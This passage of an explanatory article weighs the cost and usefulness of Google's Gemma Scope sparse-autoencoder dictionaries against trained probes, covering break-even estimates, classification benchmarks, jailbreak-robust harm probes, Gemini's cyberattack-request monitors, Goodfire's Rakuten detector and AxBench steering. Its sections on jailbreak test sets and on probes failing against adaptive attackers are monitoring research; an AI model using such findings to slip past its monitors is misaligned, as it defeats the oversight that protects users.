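| Training compute | About 6 × 10²² FLOP | Not given |

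Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 as, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The technical paper by McDougall and colleagues gives no compute figure, and Google appears not to have published one elsewhere.

We can't reliably compare the two suites by storage or total weights. Storage grew about fivefold, but a team can train any number of dictionaries on the same stored activations. One dictionary for each combination in the 2024 suite adds up to about 220 billion weights, and four or five sparsity levels would bring the total to about a trillion. "Hundreds of billions" may therefore count only one sparsity level per combination, and it is unclear how Google counted the weights in the second suite.

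### Dictionaries that span several layers

Some concepts are spread over several layers, and SAEs trained on each layer separately may capture only parts of them. A dictionary that spans several layers can represent such a concept with one latent, but it needs many more weights.

A cross-layer transcoder reads from each layer and writes to that layer and every later one, with a separate block of decoder weights for each pair. A model with L layers therefore requires L(L + 1)/2 blocks, compared with L for a set of single-layer transcoders. That is 351 blocks instead of 26 for a 26-layer model, and 903 instead of 42 for a 42-layer model. If each layer has the same number of latents, the number of decoder weights and the FLOPs of a straightforward implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers.

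McDougall and colleagues describe two ways to reduce these hardware demands. The first is a sparse kernel, code that skips the decoder's multiplications for inactive latents. In a dictionary with 262,144 latents of which 150 are active, the decoder has to add up only 150 latents' directions. The encoder must still compute every latent to find out which ones are active, and there is one encoder block per layer, so the total FLOP grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The second is to divide the weights among many chips, since the kernel does not reduce their number.

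It is unclear how much the kernels saved in the released suite. An appendix to the same paper describes them as part of experiments with BatchTopK, a training method that fixes the number of active latents per batch. The released dictionaries all use a different activation function, JumpReLU, and the team found no benefit in extending the kernels to it at this scale. According to the appendix, however, the team typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards. If the released multi-layer dictionaries were trained this way, the kernels would still have helped.

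The other saving comes from starting with the weights of finished single-layer dictionaries. Joining these together produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. The team instead went through the layers in order and, for each latent it chose, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. It then started training with many latents active and lowered the target number over 50,000 steps. In the training run that McDougall and colleagues plot, the final directions remained fairly similar to the starting ones, so training kept much of what the single-layer dictionaries had learned.

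Even so, Gemma Scope 2 reports that multi-layer dictionaries still require far more resources to train than single-layer ones. The suite includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. It includes crosscoders for all five sizes; these dictionaries cover four chosen layers of one model and need 10 decoder blocks. Cross-layer transcoders do improve the tracing of a model's computation. On a prompt for the 1B model, they accounted for any given share of the influence on the output with fewer latents than single-layer transcoders did.

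### The same compute spent on probes

Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on Gemma 2 9B with 1,000 labelled texts of 200 tokens each. The model has to process 200,000 tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

2 × (9 × 10⁹) × 200,000 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Fitting the classifier with a thousand passes over 1,000 averaged activations would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to run the model.

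The compute for the 2024 suite could train about 17 million probes (6.3 × 10²² FLOP / 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per probe). The suite's 2,000 SAEs took an average of about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, enough for nearly 9,000 probes. Google's main release has just over 30 million latents, many of which overlap. Training a probe for each question would use less compute than the suite unless users asked more than one question for every two latents.

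Using longer texts, or more of them, would increase the compute each probe takes. With 100,000 labelled texts of the same length, each probe would take 100 times as much, and the suite would still take as much compute as about 170,000 probes.

### Adding a price for labels

To add the cost of labels, we need prices. All of the following are assumptions, chosen as round numbers.

| Item | Assumed value |
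|---|---|
| Rental of one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) | $2.50 per hour |
| Speed of that GPU in practice | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Labelled texts for training and testing a probe | 1,000 |
| Labelled texts for checking a latent | 100 |
| Price of a labelled text | $0.20 |

The suite then takes about 44,000 GPU-hours, which cost $110,000. A probe takes 9 seconds of GPU time, worth about 0.6 cents, plus $200 for labels. Looking up a latent costs $20, nearly all of it for the labels that test whether the latent matches the concept. With F = $110,000, p = $200 and m = $20, the break-even number is

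N = 110,000 / (200 − 20) ≈ 611 questions

This is almost 30,000 times lower than the 17 million from compute alone. The fixed cost is the same in both calculations, but a dictionary saves its user only about half a cent of compute per question, compared with $180 of labels. Almost all of the savings therefore come from reducing the need for labels, and most of them disappear when labels already exist. For example, the XSTest prompts that Tsatsos used to build a harm probe were public. If both the probe and the latent can use such a set, the break-even number returns to the millions.

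The result also depends on costs not included in the $110,000. The following table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that storage rents for $20 per terabyte per month and that staff cost $300,000 per person per year.

| Change | Fixed cost | Saved per question | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $110,000 | $180 | 611 |
| Discarded runs used as much compute again | $220,000 | $180 | 1,222 |
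| One month's rental of 22.5 petabytes | $560,000 | $180 | 3,111 |
| Two years of one person's work | $710,000 | $180 | 3,944 |
| A language model labels texts at $0.02 each | $110,000 | $18 | 6,111 |
| Labels already exist | $110,000 | About half a cent | Many millions |

Storage could cost an outside laboratory more than compute. At these prices, storing the activations for one site of the 9B model costs about $2,200 a month, while generating them again costs about $250. Lieberum and colleagues found the reverse with Google's infrastructure, where storage was presumably much cheaper than the rental price assumed here. A laboratory that rents disks at $20 per terabyte would do better to generate activations during training, although Lieberum and colleagues expected their result to hold in general.

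The staff costs for probes are also incomplete, because building a probe takes a researcher's time. If it takes three hours at $100 an hour, and checking a latent takes one, p rises to $500 and m to $120. The $110,000 suite then breaks even at about 290 questions. But a latent that is hard to find could easily take two more hours, which would bring the saving per question back to $180.

### One dictionary instead of 2,000

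Most of the fixed cost comes from covering the whole model. A researcher who wants to detect named concepts at one layer needs only one dictionary. At the same assumed prices, generating 8 billion activations costs $250, and training a dictionary of 131,072 latents costs about $80. Training five dictionaries at different sparsity levels, to choose the best one, brings the total to about $640, which equals the saving on only four questions.

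This low figure assumes that the researcher already knows the right settings and layer, and that every lookup succeeds. If only 60% of lookups succeed and the researcher trains a probe for the others, the break-even number rises to between six and seven. Adding a week of an engineer's time, at an assumed $5,000, would raise it to about 56, which is still well below the number for the full suite.

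Google had other reasons to cover every layer. Lieberum and colleagues argue that tracing how a model reaches an answer requires dictionaries throughout the model, because the computation passes through many layers. The break-even formula leaves out this work. Dictionaries of several widths also let researchers study the method itself, for example by examining how latents split in wider dictionaries. Counting all 2,000 SAEs as the fixed cost of looking up named concepts overstates that cost, because the total includes SAEs needed only for other research.

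### Who pays once Google has released the suite

Lieberum and colleagues contrast SAEs with probes and steering vectors, calling SAEs "highly expensive and difficult to train". They say this cost limits research outside industry, and they released Gemma Scope to remove it.

Because Google has already trained the dictionaries, outsiders only have to do the work each new question requires, and loading a dictionary adds little to it. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, which hosts the dictionaries for one chat model, shows how to load one with a few lines of Python. A user still has to choose a layer, a width and a sparsity level. For most purposes, Google recommends dictionaries of about 64,000 or 256,000 latents with 30 to 60 active at a time.

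The files are large but manageable. The layer 9 files in Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att*, which holds the attention dictionaries for the 9B model, take up 28.5 gigabytes. One of the wider dictionaries there has about 1.07 billion weights, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Lieberum and colleagues found that running their SAEs and the language model at two bytes per weight, which halves the memory needed, made almost no difference to accuracy.

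The 611 questions needed to recover the suite's cost can come from many users. A hundred research groups could reach that number with six or seven questions each, and none of them would need to spend $110,000.

The published measurements don't show how often a lookup will succeed. Both Google teams note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Lieberum and colleagues also found that their dictionaries were least accurate on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because their training text was mostly English. Someone with a question about French or Polish text would therefore need to check a latent more carefully, which adds work to each question.

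### How much people have used the suites

There is little public data on reuse. In February 2025, Hugging Face, which hosts the files, was not tracking downloads for *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, a set of dictionaries from Google's 2024 suite. In March 2026, it was not tracking them for the main page of Gemma Scope 2 either. That page, where McDougall and colleagues direct users to separate pages that hold the weights, had 70 likes at the time. Likes are weak evidence of reuse because people can use the dictionaries without visiting or liking the main page.

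The Gemma models have many more downloads. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported over a billion for the whole family in August 2026. People download Gemma mostly to run it, so this figure doesn't measure how many of them use the dictionaries. But a dictionary for Gemma has many potential users, unlike one for a model that nobody outside the company can open.

In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues at Google listed some studies that used the first suite, covering hallucination, identifying secret knowledge in a model (Cywiński and colleagues), and training safer models. Counting citing papers would not measure reuse well, since one paper can cite the suite without using any of its dictionaries, while another can look up hundreds of latents.

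The break-even number of 611 includes only lookups that replace a probe someone would otherwise have trained. Cywiński and colleagues' auditor did not know the secret word, so it could not have trained a probe for it, and its lookups do not count. Their value depends on whether the auditor could have found the secret with less effort by other means, such as prompting.

The 2024 suite can still gain users. As of August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page for developers presents the second suite first but keeps the original available for people who work with Gemma 2. As long as researchers continue to study that model, they can use the original suite to investigate more questions without further training.

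## Classification tests: a ready-made dictionary against a probe trained for the task

The break-even number of 611 for Gemma Scope holds only if a latent works as well as a probe for each question. Two research groups tested this assumption in early 2025, using dictionaries that Google had already published, so neither had to train one. Both chose classification tasks, in which the researcher knows what to detect and has labelled examples of it.

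### 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which every text has one of two labels. Some tasks are easy, such as deciding whether an athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as deciding whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the last token's activation at layer 20.

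They trained ordinary probes on these activations using five methods, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks. Logistic regression was most often the best. To build a probe on a dictionary, which they call an SAE probe, they ran the encoder on the same activations and calculated for each latent i

Δ_i = | mean(f_i over positive texts) − mean(f_i over negative texts) |

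They kept the k latents with the largest Δ_i (k = 16 or 128) and fitted a logistic regression to the activity of those latents alone.

An SAE probe therefore uses labels both to choose the latents and to fit the weights. If it needs as many labelled texts as an ordinary probe, m equals p in the break-even formula and the dictionary never recovers its fixed cost. The SAE probe could still be worthwhile if it classified more accurately or needed fewer labels. Kantamneni and colleagues thought it might do so, because a classifier that uses only 16 meaningful numbers has fewer chances to fit accidental patterns than one that uses all 3,584 numbers in the activation.

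Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes by imitating a researcher who chooses among several methods for each task. The researcher trains every method, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data (labelled texts set aside for this choice), and then measures its AUC on separate test data. The team did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC is what the dictionary contributes. Reporting the best of many SAE probes on the test data would have exaggerated their value, because with enough attempts one of them would do well by luck.

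With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the imaginary researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. This slightly lowered the average test AUC, because the SAE probes that did best on the validation data were, on average, a little worse on the test data than the methods they replaced.

### Four harder conditions

Ordinary probes have an advantage when good labels are plentiful, so Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder in four ways.

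| Condition | What varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Choice of methods with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of the examples were positive | Choice of methods with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of the training labels were flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
| Distribution shift | Test texts in another language, with altered names, or from a harder version of the task | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

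SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four settings. The result for few labels matters most for costs, because nearly all of the savings in the Gemma Scope estimate came from labels. If SAE probes had reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the examples, the savings on probes could have covered the cost of training a dictionary, but the SAE probes showed no such gain at any of the 20 training sizes.

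The test of distribution shift covered only eight tasks, but one of them shows how a latent can fail. A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They checked the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that its activity depended on the language.

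Good latents could also have misleading descriptions. The best single latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o had described it as responding to "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it, although labelled examples would have revealed it at once. The best latent for headlines from the Obama administration had an AUC of 0.782 but responded to strings of numbers, and it probably worked because of an accidental pattern in the dataset. A quick lookup by description could therefore miss a useful latent or select one that works for the wrong reason.

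Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries from another group, and again found no overall advantage. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How a weak baseline can favour the dictionary

These results contradict *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), in which Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons. They took each latent's highest activation across all tokens of the prompt, which can capture evidence that the last token lacks.

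Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The share of tasks on which SAE probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. Anthropic had given its ordinary probe the highest value of each position in the activation, which works poorly because a single position rarely has a meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

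score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s)

The vector q determines how much weight each token t receives, and v determines what the probe extracts from it. When this probe was included among the ordinary methods, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent gain had come from comparing a method that uses the whole text with one that uses only its end.

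### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained probes to detect whether a user intends harm, even when the request includes a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply. They labelled a harmful request as "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked.

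The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Smith and colleagues added four jailbreaks to the harmful requests, including two role-playing prompts and a string of characters found by an automated search. They also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final training set had 4,046 examples.

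The test on unfamiliar data used 3,850 prompts from other datasets. It included two jailbreaks that the probes had never seen and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters. A probe that had only learned to recognise the training jailbreaks would fail.

A linear probe on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data well. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

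The first Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model were not trained on its replies, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. To measure how much relevant information the dictionary loses, they also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. With the original dictionary, this probe scored lower than one trained on raw activations, by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The additional training reduced the difference on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039. The reconstruction is thus missing some of the information that helps a probe generalize to new jailbreaks, and no choice of latents can restore it.

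A score of 0.999 is unusual for a harm probe. Tsatsos's probes, trained on 450 prompts, scored much lower on OR-Bench. Smith and colleagues had nine times as many examples and deliberately included harmless prompts that look harmful.

They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. Their team stopped prioritising fundamental research on SAEs but kept them as one of its tools. They also cited other negative results, including work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did. Google continued to work on dictionaries, however, and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the post. McDougall and Conmy, two of the post's co-authors, led the paper on it.

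### What defenders of SAEs reply

Defenders of SAEs object that Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer for all 113 tasks. A model may represent a concept with a few latents at one layer and spread it over many at another. At an unsuitable layer, an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals, while an SAE probe can use only the k latents it has selected. The researchers chose layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there, so the choice favours those probes to some extent. Testing every method at several layers would show how much this matters, but the dictionary would then require more compute because each layer needs its own trained SAE.

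A broader objection is that neither group tested discovery. A linear probe has an advantage by design when it is given clean labelled examples of a concept. One reader of the DeepMind post suggested that an SAE latent might correctly capture the model's own notion of harm, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. Such a latent would score worse than the probe on the classification test but predict the model's behaviour better. The reader proposed testing whether latents predict behaviour such as refusal.

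Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage. Their result still applies to the Gemma Scope estimate, which counts only lookups that replace a probe.

Another defence of dictionaries, raised in the discussion of Smith and colleagues' post, is that they can help when suitable labels are unavailable. A commenter who had worked on SHIFT, a method that edits a classifier using SAE latents, gave the example of a classifier that predicts professions from biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A researcher who suspects this can remove the latents for gender without data that separates gender from profession. The commenter conceded that deleting gendered words also works well in this case, which makes the example weaker evidence that a dictionary is needed.

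### Finding faults in a dataset

Both groups found SAEs useful for checking their training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They corrected this and other differences before training, so the linear probe's near-perfect score depended partly on the SAE.

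Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mostly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, another latent did not match many of the labels. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, the majority classification differed from the label for 25% of them.

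In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same problem with an ordinary probe. For the ChatGPT texts, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. The dictionary was more convenient because its latents already had descriptions, and it can separate several patterns that a single probe would blend.

A dictionary used to find faults in a dataset does not have to belong to the model that the researcher wants to monitor. Smith and colleagues point out that these faults are properties of the texts, so a researcher can look for them with a dictionary for Gemma 2 and then train a probe on a different, larger model. The computation used to train one dictionary can therefore benefit work on other models too.

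### Comparing trained latents with random ones

A latent that separates two classes may do so by chance, because a dictionary has tens of thousands to choose from. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an SAE's success comes from having so many latents to choose from. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which some weights were random. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, or $30 at the rental price assumed for Gemma Scope.

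They made three kinds of partly random SAE:

- One has a decoder with fixed random directions, but its encoder learns as usual.
- Another has a decoder that can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The last has an encoder with fixed random weights, so training can change only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

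For each concept, the researchers used labelled examples to find the one latent that best separated the classes, then tested how accurately it classified new text. Overall, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines scored 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The random-encoder version is the fairest comparison for detection, because a detector uses only the encoder. When about 225 latents were active per token, the random encoder scored 0.65 and the trained one 0.70. Three-quarters of the trained encoder's improvement over guessing thus came from picking the best of 73,728 random directions with labelled data. The decoder that must stay near its starting point is less random than that constraint suggests, because a direction that begins at right angles to a concept can still turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

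Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe latents and then predict from each description which texts would activate the latent. These predictions were 87% accurate for the baselines and 90% for the trained SAEs, so a good description is weak evidence that an SAE has found a concept used by the model being studied. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. They did not test probes on raw activations, so the experiment cannot show whether probes are better.

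### New combinations of concepts

A probe may also fail when familiar concepts appear in unfamiliar combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in artificial data where the true concepts were known. Each example's concepts were a list of numbers z, mostly zeros, and its activation was y = Wz. The matrix W compresses many concepts into fewer dimensions, as a language model is thought to do.

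Suppose training examples contain concepts 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A classifier for concept 1 can then score well by partly relying on concept 2, since concept 1 always appears with it. It will fail on an example with concepts 1 and 3. A harm probe could make the same mistake if all its harmful training prompts shared a style.

Compression makes this harder to avoid. If a model has a million concepts of which 100 are active at once, a method that searches for the best sparse combination could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, but an activation with 4,096 dimensions falls well between them. Both are also for recovering all the active concepts, whereas a monitoring team may need only one.

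Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested linear probes, several kinds of SAE, and older methods that run a new search for every activation. Given the true matrix W, the search classified new combinations with about 97% accuracy. In a more realistic test, where it had to learn W from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more concepts, it failed to learn good directions and did worse than the probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

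Sun, Wang and Hu traced several faults of SAEs to the encoder, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the dictionary was the main limit. Replacing the encoder with a full search did not help much, because the directions in the dictionary were wrong. If this finding is right, a laboratory can't fix an inaccurate dictionary by using more compute each time it reads an activation.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran the methods on activations from Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over eight text-classification tasks, accuracy was 95.62% for the linear probe, 94.63% for a probe on all the latents of an SAE, and 95.79% for the search with a learned dictionary. These tasks don't test new combinations, and they know of no public benchmark that does, so their evidence that linear probes fail on new combinations comes from artificial data. Smith and colleagues' probe did work on new jailbreaks in a real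 model, but they had trained it on varied jailbreaks so that it would.

Korznikov and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model with tasks from the same benchmark, and their best single latents were about 72% accurate. The two groups trained different dictionaries, so the comparison with the accuracies above is rough, but it suggests how much accuracy a researcher may lose by looking up one latent instead of training a classifier on all of them. AxBench, which mainly compares steering methods, also tests concept detection, and Qwen-Scope applies latents to toxicity classification.

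### The compute needed to run a detector

A company that monitors every conversation must run its detector on every token. Take a model whose activations are 4,096 numbers wide and a dictionary with 65,536 latents. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by one weight, which makes 4,096 multiplications per token. The full encoder does this for every latent:

4,096 × 65,536 = 268,435,456 multiplications

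Whether a company needs the full encoder depends on the type of SAE. Google's dictionaries use JumpReLU, in which latent i has its own threshold θ_i:

f_i(x) = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise, where z_i = w_i · x + b_i

This formula doesn't depend on the other latents, so the company can extract one latent's weights and discard the rest. Running that latent then takes the same amount of compute as running a probe. In a top-k SAE, however, a latent is active only if its z_i is among the k largest, so the company has to calculate every z_i to know whether any one latent is active.

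| Detector | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 |
| One JumpReLU latent | 4,096 |
| SAE probe on 128 JumpReLU latents | About 524,000 |
| One latent in a top-k SAE with 65,536 latents | About 268 million |
| Running an 8-billion-parameter model | About 8 billion |

Running the full encoder adds only about 3% to the compute of an 8-billion-parameter model, and its weights take up about 540 megabytes of memory at two bytes each. The encoder does as many multiplications as 65,536 linear probes. Few monitoring systems will need that many probes, so the full encoder makes sense mainly for someone who wants to explore what is active in the model.

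Running a search for each activation, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend, takes far more compute. Each step multiplies by the dictionary twice, which takes about 75 million multiplications with their 16,384 latents and Gemma 2 2B's activations of 2,304 numbers. Assuming 100 steps, the search would take about 7.5 billion multiplications, more than the model uses to process a token.

### Google's probes for Gemini

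Google has used probes in public versions of Gemini. The deployment drew on findings by Kramár and colleagues, who built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to detect because they resemble ordinary questions about defending a computer system. The alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, which could double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the first.

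The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 make up only 0.5% of the average. The team designed probes that look for the most suspicious part of the text instead. One type, called MultiMax, uses several sets of weights and adds up the highest score that each set gives to any token:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

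Here y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and v_h is one set of weights. Another type of probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Both types worked on long prompts after training only on short ones, which avoids the much higher cost of training on long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and better than the smaller Flash Lite, when those models were given the prompt and told to classify it. They measured performance with a weighted error rate that penalised false alarms most, since most users are harmless. The probe they selected needed over 10,000 times less compute than the language models they compared it with.

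Combining a probe with a language model, Flash, gave the lowest error. The probe classifies the prompts it scores very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. When 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Another setting had a lower test loss than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much to run, so Flash can have processed only about 2% of the prompts, if those were of average length.

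Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe, and that jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remain partly unsolved. The comparison included no SAE probes, so it doesn't show how a dictionary would have done.

The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose and improve programs, to search for better probe designs, and one of its designs outperformed the earlier types. They also trained the same probe many times from different random starting points and kept the best. If software takes over more of this work, p will fall and the break-even number will rise.

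### SAE probes at Rakuten

The best published case for SAE probes in a commercial product is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. It describes a system that finds personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The system labels each token, in English and Japanese, as part of a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. Goodfire trained it only on artificial messages, to protect users' privacy, and tested it on real ones.

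Goodfire read activations from a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, running alongside the model that answers users, rather than from the answering model itself. It trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Llama, then trained some probes on the latents and others on the raw activations. The SAE probes found more of the personal information than either ordinary probes or probes that learn which tokens to attend to, and their advantage was greatest on real messages.

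This contradicts the results of Kantamneni's and Smith's groups, and Goodfire says it was surprised. Goodfire suggests four possible reasons: a larger difference between training and test data, a smaller dictionary relative to the width of the activations, a task that labels single tokens instead of whole prompts, and text in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The language may well matter, since the SAE probes were no better than ordinary ones on English text alone, with training and test messages of the same kind.

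Goodfire also tested DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, after training it further for this task. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal information, and did better when finding at least half of an item counted as a success. On these figures, Rakuten could have detected personal information at least as well without any interpretability tool.

The savings that Goodfire reports don't depend on the dictionary either, since Goodfire notes that ordinary probes on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, would bring the same savings. Its SAE probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, two commercial models that performed about as well when asked to find the information. (On its customer page, Goodfire gives the range as 15 to 500 times.) The SAE probe also scored 96% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed items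 and false alarms, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B itself to do the task.

Most of the system's computation goes into running the second model, Llama, which needs about 8 billion multiplications per token. Goodfire's SAE has to compute all its latents to rank them, but that adds only about 134 million. Google avoids running a second model by reading activations that Gemini has already computed. A company that buys access to another company's model usually can't do this, because it never sees the activations.

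Goodfire justifies its approach by the number of future uses. Retraining DeBERTa to find a new kind of information could make it worse at finding the old kinds, while a company that already runs Llama can add another probe at almost no running cost without changing the existing ones. This is a good reason to keep a second model running, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations, which need no dictionary. The dictionary's fixed cost is justified only if it improves accuracy, as it did on Rakuten's messages, or if its latents help engineers see what a probe has learned. Goodfire says it found the latents easy to interpret in early checks, but it has not published those results.

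## AxBench: steering with ready-made features or with a vector trained per concept

Researchers use directions to change a model's behaviour as well as to classify text. Templeton and colleagues found that latents often steered Claude 3 Sonnet better than vectors built from one or two examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark led from Stanford University, used much more data to build the vectors and compared methods for steering and concept detection on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

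### How the benchmark works

AxBench takes its concepts from the written descriptions of latents in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each of two layers per model, the main set has 500 concepts, each paired with one latent. This helps the SAE, because every concept already has a latent that is supposed to represent it.

A language model then writes the training texts for each concept. Some are replies to ordinary instructions, written to include the concept, and others leave it out. Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code page lists the cost of these texts as less than $0.01 per concept. The estimate for Gemma Scope was based on an assumed $0.20 per labelled text.

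AxBench scores detection by how well each method separates texts with the concept from texts without it. A harder version has 100 negative texts for each positive one, because in real monitoring a concept may appear in fewer than 1% of texts.

To score steering, AxBench has the model respond to instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of user requests, while each method pushes it towards a concept. A version of GPT-4o rates every reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

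score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

Two replies from a later experiment in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrate the scoring. When a latent for alcohol was amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. The reply received 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When a latent for China was amplified, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply received 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

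### Steering scores

The methods differ in what they need for each new concept. Prompting needs only an instruction to mention the concept. LoRA, a common form of finetuning, trains small matrices that modify the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a similar edit to the activations. A difference-of-means vector needs labelled texts but no training. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction w for both detection and steering. ReLU(w · x) detects the concept, and adding w to the activations should make the model write about it.

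These are the scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, out of a maximum of 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
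| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 |

On the 2B model, prompting again beat ReFT-r1, which beat difference of means, which beat the SAE. On detection, difference of means was among the best methods and ReFT-r1 was competitive.

Using labelled texts to find the latent that best detects a concept did not improve steering, and the probe's weights made the worst steering vectors in the table. Statistical theory explains part of this. Suppose that activations with and without a concept follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, and that v is the difference between their means. The best linear classifier then has the weights

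w = Σ⁻¹v

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. This makes classification more accurate, but w may point in a different direction from v, the average change that accompanies the concept. For a similar reason, Jørgensen and Hansen steer with an SAE's decoder directions rather than its encoder weights, which serve to detect a latent and may also reflect other signals.

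### The low cost of the alternatives

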